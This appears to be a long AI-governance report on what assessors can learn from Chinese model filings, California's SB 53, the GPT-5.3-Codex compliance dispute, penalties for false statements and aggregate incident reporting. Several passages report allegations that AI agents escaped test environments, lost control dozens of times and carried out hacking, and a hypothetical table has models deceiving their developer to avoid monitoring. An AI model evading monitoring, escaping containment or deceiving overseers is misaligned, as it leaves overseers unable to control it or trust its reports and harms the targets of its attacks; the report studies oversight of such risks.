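| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

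The last row is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. The document requires these questions to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't avoid politics altogether.

Each company writes its own test questions, so the difference between a 96% refusal rate at one company and a 98% rate at another may reflect the questions more than the models. The rates also don't show how severe the failures were. A chatbot that gives 80 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes, whether those answers contain mild stereotypes or calls for violence.

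Refusal rates are also weak evidence of what a model can do. If a keyword filter blocks a question about explosives before it reaches the model, the service counts as having refused. The underlying model may still be able to answer, and someone who downloads an open version can run it without the filter. An assessor of severe risks would want to know what the unfiltered model can do.

The tests run by officials may be better for comparing companies, if every company is asked the same questions. The CAC has not explained what it tests, but the industry insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that the top priority was whether content was acceptable.

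### What the CAC publishes

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November, gives the latest totals. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed their filings, 133 of them in the previous two months. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a filed model.

Earlier figures come from the CAC through Cui (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

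| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | No figure |
| July 2025 | More than 490 | No figure |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The filing totals count services, not distinct models or frontier developers. One company can file several products, and many of the services are probably small. The CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

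The list of generative AI services identifies each service, the company behind it, its location and the date of filing. The algorithm registry says slightly more about how a system works. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 public entries, most of which were a single page with six short answers. The entry for "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo, explains the ranking roughly like this:

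> Ranking score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

The entry does not explain how Weibo measures popularity or sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du observe that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. They studied the registry's user manual for what else companies had to supply and found that the public sees only part of each filing.

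| Subject | Published | Kept by the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its service | Names, location, filing date | Responsible staff, internal procedures |
| How the system works | A few general sentences | A longer account of the algorithm and its risks |
| Training data | Little or nothing | Name and source of each dataset, whether inputs include personal data |
| Safety | Little or nothing | Self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, officials' own tests |

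The training-data entry is from the 2022 manual for algorithm filings, and the form may have changed. If companies complete it fully, the CAC knows more about the sources of their data than the public can learn from a summary under California's AB 2013. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code or give officials direct access to the algorithms. They cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a regulator has understood every document in its files.

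The filing dates and locations in the public part still have some uses. Filing dates show when a Chinese company was ready to offer a service at home, and an assessor can compare them with release dates abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval. Locations show how geographically concentrated the industry is. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026).

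The most promising public data may be the model names that applications must display. A researcher could collect these names for the 955 registered applications and estimate how many depend on the same few models. This would be inexpensive evidence about part of the AI supply chain, one of the gaps the UN Panel has listed. The estimate would cover only applications for the Chinese public and would not show how heavily people used each one.

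The notices also record new kinds of product. The latest batch included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple had extended the filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, so the registry is not limited to Chinese companies. Sabio warns, however, that foreign-owned companies can struggle to get approval.

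A new registry entry means that officials accepted a service under Chinese rules. It does not show whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers. It would be a serious mistake for an assessor to present the entry as proof that the model is safe in the sense used by the International AI Safety Report.

### Severe risks in newer Chinese documents

Chinese policy on severe risks has moved faster than the published filing requirements. In September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework discusses the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. Western frontier AI frameworks cover much the same concerns. But the Chinese framework is guidance, and it does not set a dangerous-capability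 test that companies must pass before filing.

The refusal questions in the 2024 technical document have to cover only two of its five groups of risks, socialist values and discrimination. The socialist values group includes terrorism and violence, so a company might well include a question about weapons. But the company could pass without testing whether its model gives a novice useful help. The document also has no equivalent of OpenAI's capability tiers.

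Public test results from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, probably contain better evidence on severe risks than hundreds of registry entries. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross, on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and concluded that none had crossed a red line. Models have advanced a long way since then, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

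Several developments since then could affect the filings. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July and that China's main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law. A general AI law would be the obvious place to require testing for dangerous capabilities. The newsletter also reports that a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, which suggests the regulator's daily work still centers on content.

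### Legal limits on sending the files abroad

The strictest limits on disclosure apply to the officials who hold the files. Article 19 of the 2023 measures lets regulators ask a provider about its training data, labeling rules and algorithms. It also forbids anyone involved in an assessment or inspection from leaking state secrets, business secrets or personal information, or illegally providing them to others. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar rule for all state bodies.

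The word "illegally" implies that a lawful transfer is possible. But unlike the EU's AI Act, Article 19 does not name any foreign recipient. If the UN Panel asked an official for a file, the official would probably need approval from well above the CAC department that received it, and the decision would be at least as much political as legal.

State secrecy could prevent a transfer even if the company agreed to it. A self-assessment is not automatically a state secret, but the authorities could classify one if its disclosure would harm national security or interests. Test results that show how to make a popular chatbot produce banned political content might qualify. The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. Routine notes from the CAC's tests could easily fall into this category.

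A public records request is unlikely to get around these rules. China's regulations on open government information let citizens and organizations request official records, but they exclude state secrets. An authority may release business secrets only if the company consents or if withholding them would seriously harm the public interest. A request for aggregate figures, such as the average number of test rounds before approval, is more likely to succeed.

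The company has more freedom with its own copy, as in California and the EU, but it must follow China's data export rules. It needs a CAC security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, it has had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told it to or have published a notice that covers the data. Exports of personal information can also need approval, depending on how many people the information covers and how sensitive it is.

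These rules affect the five attachments differently. The service agreement is usually public. A table of refusal rates contains no personal information and would probably need no export approval, but records of real conversations with users might need it. Few companies would volunteer the keyword list, which is commercially unimportant but politically sensitive because it shows which terms a company thinks the authorities want it to block.

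Whether a Chinese developer can share information also depends on who requests it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The UN Panel is neither, but the EU's AI Office arguably comes closer because it is an enforcement body, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's approval before answering one of its information requests. A voluntary request from a scientific panel could therefore be easier to answer than a compulsory one from a regulator.

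Individuals face greater risks than companies. China's Counter-Espionage Law, broadened in 2023, covers illegally providing classified material or other documents and data related to national security and interests. An assessor who asked an employee in Shanghai for unpublished test results could put that person in danger. It is safer to ask the company formally and to use what Chinese developers already publish. DeepSeek, for example, included safety evaluations with its September 2025 *Nature* article on the R1 model.

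### Incident reports inside China

Two sets of Chinese rules could produce reports when an AI system goes wrong. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty would produce many reports about text and images, but it is poorly suited to reporting an escaped AI agent.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who operates a network in China, whether or not an incident involves AI. An ordinary company must report a "relatively major" incident to its provincial CAC within four hours, compared with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) are enough to make an incident "relatively major", a threshold far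 below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. After dealing with the incident, the company must also send a fuller report that includes the cause and the lessons learned.

If something like the Hugging Face intrusion happened between two Chinese companies, the victim would be the more obvious company to report it. The developer might also have to report it if its own network had failed badly enough. But reporting depends on damage to networks, data and the public. If an agent deceived its developer but caused no damage, the developer would probably not have to report it, although California's fourth category might cover such a case. The CAC's files would therefore contain better evidence about AI-driven cyberattacks than about warning signs inside a laboratory.

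### The incident channel with the United States

Chinese officials have supported international cooperation on AI safety more clearly than they have supported releasing files. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 favored sharing information about AI safety risks and threats. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), said China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States. China did not offer the UN Panel a particular record in either statement.

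The most specific commitment is between China and the United States. The two governments held a first AI dialogue during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both announced a channel for incidents and another dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical, differing mainly in that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text has "AI". SI is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the wording does not imply that the channel is only for machines more capable than people.

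In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging testing methods could help assessors more than the alerts, because governments can publish a method without exposing a company. If both countries used the same test for loss of control, the UN Panel could compare Chinese and American models more easily.

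A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No detailed procedure for the channel is known to have followed.

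Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives more detail on what remains to be settled. It calls for rules on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country does not comply. It also argues that without notifications nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing. This resembles an assessor's argument for access, but the commentary proposes sharing between two governments, not with a scientific panel.

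The commentary also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested in a conversation that California could build trust and a framework for cooperation before Washington did. SB 53 makes this difficult, because a Californian incident report would probably have to go through Washington, where the Trade Secrets Act would limit what officials could pass on to Beijing.

An alert would also be hard for the UN Panel to obtain afterward, because the sending government would have shared it in confidence and the receiving government would not want to put future alerts at risk. The Panel could more realistically ask the two countries to publish their agreed definition of an incident and, later, the number of alerts each year. Even the definition would be useful, since Chinese, American and European rules currently count different events as incidents.

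## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and penalties for false statements

An assessor who relies on a developer's safety documents needs a reason to believe them. California's SB 53 provides one by letting the state fine a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework or misleads people about it. The first public dispute over these rules began in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect.

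### The February allegation

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks.

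Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Some safeguards stop people from misusing the model, and OpenAI listed several of these, including automated monitoring and an access program for trusted users. Others protect against the model itself deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards of this second kind.

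OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra protections only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

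OpenAI has to be right both that the framework requires the protections only for models with autonomy and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. If autonomy is not a condition, the model needed the protections however it performed.

Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed the first point, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project disputed the second, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

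OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because its proxy tests had not shown any. The same system card describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" and make coherent progress "across long horizons". OpenAI may define long-range autonomy more strictly than that, but a cautious company would have applied the same standard to both capabilities.

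OpenAI used the system card to explain how it interpreted its framework, instead of revising the framework first. An outside reader has no good way to tell whether the explanation changed what the framework required or only restated it. If it changed the requirements, it was arguably a material modification, which OpenAI then had to publish and justify. Otherwise, OpenAI had no further obligation.

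### A new framework, a new allegation and a lawsuit

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May was a clearer legal document, but it led to a simpler allegation. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model in four areas of risk and give it a risk tier. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

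OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This is a fair answer for cyber capabilities, where the two policies overlap, but a weaker one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

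The September allegation is stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have broken the framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its transparency reports, those reports may be incomplete, because they must summarize such results.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over either allegation. When Nolan asked in February, Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The investigation he has made public began in August and concerned the Hugging Face intrusion. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

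California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53.

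The state's central claim is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI replies that it has published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

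### What the rules prohibit

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, has two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements. The first applies to every frontier developer and covers statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers and covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law.

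A large developer also faces a penalty for:

- failing to publish or send a document that meets the law's requirements
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The good-faith exception does not cover these three failures. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading of the framework might protect its statements about compliance, but it would not excuse the release if a court decided that the framework required the missing safeguards.

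Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but cannot be fined under it. Legislators softened these rules shortly before passing the bill. Their changes to address opponents' concerns included adding the good-faith exception and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

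| Jurisdiction | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | A false statement by a large frontier developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
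| China | False materials or concealment used to obtain an algorithm filing | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and loss of the filing |

New York reduced its penalties much as California did. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. In China the fine is trivial, but a company can also lose its filing, which is a stronger deterrent because it can stop the company from offering its service.

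Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which will give it a better way to find false statements than the other two states have. A company that claims to have run a test could then expect an auditor to ask for the results.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act covers negligent as well as intentional violations. It also covers "incomplete" information, which California's bans do not mention. But it mainly concerns information that providers supply at the Commission's request, which assessors cannot normally read. California's penalty is much smaller, but it covers the public documents that assessors use.

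### The arithmetic of deterrence

A $1 million penalty would be unwelcome but bearable for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, since it equals 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

| Penalty | Share of $50 billion | Time to earn it |
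|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation ($1 million) | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| California's maximum in the earlier bill ($10 million) | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| New York's maximum for a repeated violation ($3 million) | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| The EU's ceiling (3%, or $1.5 billion) | 3% | 11 days |

The EU's ceiling is 1,500 times California's. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it uses annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the EU uses turnover in the previous financial year, when OpenAI was smaller. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, and may well stay far below the ceiling. Even so, a fine of one-tenth of the ceiling would be $150 million.

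Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. For example, a misleading sentence that appears in three system cards could be one violation or three. California's complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every one of those events had been a reportable critical safety incident that OpenAI failed to report, the maximum penalty would be about $80 million, or 14 hours of OpenAI's revenue. That scenario is very unlikely because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

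Whether a fine deters also depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. As a rough test, a company that cares only about money will obey when

> probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a new model by a week, and the model would bring in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue. The delay would cost about $96 million in sales, if customers did not buy later instead. A single Californian penalty could not outweigh that loss even if it were certain. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh it if the chance of receiving the full fine were above 6.4%. California's original $10 million maximum would also have been less than the lost sales, so legislators weakened an already weak deterrent when they cut it.

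### What else discourages false statements

Some older laws can expose developers to larger penalties than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count thousands of violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The Attorney General is using the same law against OpenAI, which does not require proof that the company intended to mislead. By its terms, SB 53 adds to the duties in other laws instead of replacing them.

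California wants money and an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to change its conduct. Limits on how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than a fine. Bonta's office also has other influence over OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state secured concessions during the company's restructuring to ensure that it would prioritize safety.

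Other states have started their own inquiries. In a joint letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts elsewhere criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena later that month. Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* that Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. A company that makes the same false claim to everyone could have to defend it in several courts.

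Private groups can sue too. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence against them. One warning, from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, is that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

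Share offerings also give companies a strong incentive to disclose accurately. Under US securities law, investors who buy in a public offering can sue if the registration documents contain a material falsehood or omit a fact that makes them misleading. Good faith is generally not a defense for the company. If investors bought $50 billion of shares and lost 2% because of a concealed safety problem, their claims could reach $1 billion. The law is meant to protect investors, but assessors can read the same filings, and they should usually trust a specific admission there more than a reassuring blog post.

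Employees are the most likely to know that a statement is false. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in a report. Once directors have read an employee's warning that a published claim is wrong, the company would struggle to argue that it repeated the claim in good faith. If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

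Reputation also matters, though it is hard to measure. The Midas Project's allegations brought OpenAI some unfavorable coverage but did not visibly change its practice. Seven months later, the group was making much the same complaint about newer models. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use of its models. The later incidents involved different models, so they do not prove the February allegation, but they do show why the missing safeguards mattered.

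### What an assessor can rely on

The ban on false statements makes some kinds of claim more trustworthy than others.

| What a developer does | Does California's ban help? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a specific test result | Yes, if a false result would be material |
| Describes its safeguards as "robust" | Rarely, because the word is hard to prove false |
| Omits a failed test | Only if the omission makes another statement misleading |
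| Accurately reports a weak test | No |

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes an honest report of limited evidence. On one benchmark of attacks on web applications, the model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, which OpenAI saw as a potential sign of greater consistency. But technical problems limited the test to 34 of its 40 challenges, with three attempts at each, so the difference amounts to about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI disclosed the number of challenges and attempts, and nothing about the claim is false. The ban on false statements gives an assessor more reason to believe the 90% score, but it cannot make the difference between the models meaningful.

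Assessors could make better use of the ban on false statements by asking developers their own questions. The ban arguably covers a developer's written answer to the UN Panel about catastrophic risk, because its wording is not limited to published documents or to statements made to California. A developer could answer "How do you manage loss of control?" with a paragraph that nobody could prove false, but to answer "How many times since January has an agent reached the internet without permission, and which logs did you search?" it would have to give a number that could turn out to be wrong. The developer could decline to answer, but the Panel could publish the refusal, which is also informative.

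A false statement can be penalized only if someone discovers it. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies are trusted to disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. California's lawsuit suggests that verification is difficult even with subpoenas. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of every incident it knew about. If the Attorney General cannot obtain the full record, an assessor should not assume that the threat of a penalty has kept false claims out of the public record.

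The investigation has nonetheless produced a figure for losses of control, 80 or more, that no mandatory report had made public. Anyone can cite it from the complaint, as long as they present it as the state's account of what OpenAI told investigators. A trial could make the underlying list public, with dates and descriptions.

### Whether liability makes companies write less

Somebody might later call any specific sentence in a safety document false. A lawyer can reduce that risk by replacing "we will run this test before every release" with "we assess models as appropriate". SB 53 makes this more tempting because a company chooses its own commitments and then becomes liable for breaking them, so the easiest way to comply is to choose commitments that are easy to keep. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

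Research on company disclosures to investors gives this worry some support. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied 827 disclosure lawsuits and found that companies provided less information after investors sued them. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress reduced liability for such forecasts in 1995. The effect may be smaller for AI safety documents, because they have different readers and many are required by law, but the same legal departments will review them.

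No comparable evidence exists yet for SB 53. Zhu found that most changes to existing safety commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Legal caution could explain this, but so could competition or a change of mind. California's maximum penalty is so low that it probably has little effect on how OpenAI writes its disclosures. The state's lawsuit is more likely to have an effect, because the state is using OpenAI's past assurances about monitoring and secure testing against the company.

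If companies stopped calling their safeguards robust, assessors would know about as much as before, but they would lose a great deal if companies stopped publishing unfavorable test results, forecasts of dangerous capabilities, or early incident reports that later turn out to contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected and extended its account of the Hugging Face intrusion several times between July and August. A company that feared each correction would be used as evidence against it might have waited until its investigation was complete, or published only what it was sure of.

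The good-faith exception is a sensible response to this problem because it lets a company publish a preliminary finding if it had reasonable grounds at the time. With that protection in place, California could raise its penalty for deliberate lies without punishing honest mistakes. The EU's rule discourages silence in another way, since a provider that gives the Commission an incomplete answer risks a fine. California could apply that idea to its required summaries by listing the results each one must contain, which would make a vague summary riskier for a developer than a detailed one.

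## California's first annual report and the use of aggregate figures

Cal OES has no clear authority to send its incident reports to an international body, but SB 53 requires it to write an annual report based on them. The first, due on 1 January 2027, must give the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. It will probably also become public, and would then be the first official summary of California's confidential AI incident reports that an assessor can cite.

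### What the annual report must cover

The duty is in subdivision (g) of section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It sets no format and no list of figures, so Cal OES could arguably comply with one sentence giving the number of incidents. The office must leave out anything that another law prohibits it from releasing, and any information that would compromise:

- a developer's trade secrets
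- a developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- US national security

This is stricter than the rule for sending an incident report to the Governor, which only requires officials to consider these risks. A number alone will rarely compromise any of the four, but a description might. For example, an account of how an agent escaped a test environment could help someone attack the same developer.

Subdivision (g) does not cover internal-use summaries. Cal OES can count the incidents that involved internal use, but it has no duty to disclose the risks developers described in their summaries. It could publish the number of summaries it has received without revealing their contents.

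The annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed "since the preceding report". The first one presumably goes back to January 2026, when the law took effect, but it may omit incidents from the end of the year. A developer that discovers an incident on 20 December has until 4 January to report it. Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but the section sets no deadline for the review.

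The first report is not known to have appeared. In August 2026, the state's register of mandated reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no report on AI incidents. Subdivision (g) does not expressly require publication. However, the register has a space for a link to each report, Cal OES lists its other reports to legislators online, and the public-records exemption for incident reports does not mention the annual report.

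New York and Illinois will require similar reports with broader contents but the same exclusions, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Anonymized, aggregated incident information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
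| Other information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended changes to the law | Not required | Yes, if any | Yes, if any |
| Recipients | Legislature, Governor | Governor, legislative leaders, senior members of two committees | General Assembly, Governor |

The wider contents of New York's report could include figures from internal-use summaries, such as how many developers had found that an unreleased model crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

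The EU's AI Act has no known provision requiring the AI Office to publish annual figures on serious incidents involving general-purpose models, but the Office could produce them more easily than Cal OES. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission released a template in November 2025 with set fields for providers to complete. AI Office staff can count these answers directly, whereas Cal OES staff have to read and classify each developer's short statement.

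### How a published figure avoids the confidentiality rules

Suppose Cal OES staff read ten incident reports and find that in four cases the developer learned of the incident from an outsider. If they publish that count, an assessor can cite it as evidence that developers' own monitoring misses many incidents, even though the reports themselves remain confidential.

California can publish aggregate figures without sharing the underlying records, so the UN Panel could use the figures even though SB 53's list of permitted recipients omits international bodies. The Panel would not need to store data securely or promise confidentiality, and all member states would get the same information at the same time. Regulators in other industries similarly publish figures drawn from companies' confidential data.

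The assessor has to trust that officials classified the reports correctly, and cannot go back to the files with a new question. It would therefore help if the Panel sent Cal OES a blank table months before the next report, so that the office could fill in whatever the law allows. This would be a much smaller request than asking for documents, and Cal OES could grant it without an amendment to SB 53.

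### Three incidents and six developers

Aggregation protects companies only when there are enough of them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight large developers. Suppose it covers six and Cal OES reviews three incidents in a year. Developer A had two, in which models its staff were using deceived the company to avoid its monitoring. Developer B had one, in which it lost control of a model a customer was using, and someone was injured.

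An assessor would want to see the incidents by type and by whether they involved internal use:

| Type of incident | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, with injury | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control, with injury | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception of the developer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Official statisticians often publish figures on industries with few companies, and they have standard rules for what to withhold. Under a minimum-cell-size rule, they withhold any figure based on too few cases. Agencies choose different minimums, but even a lenient minimum of three would remove every 1 and 2 from the table, leaving only the zeros and the overall total.

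The remaining zeros would still let a reader see that every loss of control happened outside internal use and that every deception happened during internal use, and work out that there was one incident of one type and two of the other. To prevent this, statisticians would also blank some of the zeros, which they call secondary suppression.

A dominance rule withholds a figure when a few contributors account for most of it. One version withholds a total if the two largest contributors make up more than 85% of it. Developers A and B account for all three incidents, so this version would withhold the overall total too. Such rules exist because each company knows its own figure. Developer B could subtract its one incident from the total and learn that its competitors had two.

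SB 53 does not require Cal OES to follow either rule, and applying both strictly would be excessive. Learning that some competitor had two incidents would give Developer B almost no commercial advantage. Cal OES should publish the total even if it is small, and could probably publish the split by type too. It should be more cautious with more detailed breakdowns.

Combining several years would help very slowly. The table has eight combinations of type and use, so at three incidents a year, spread evenly, it would take eight years to reach three in each. By then the early figures would describe obsolete models.

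A wider reporting duty would produce larger numbers, but one company might still dominate them. If Cal OES received 90 reports and 80 of them, roughly the number of losses of control in California's complaint, came from OpenAI, that company would account for 89% of the total. An assessor would need to know that the published figures mostly described one company's models before drawing conclusions about the industry.

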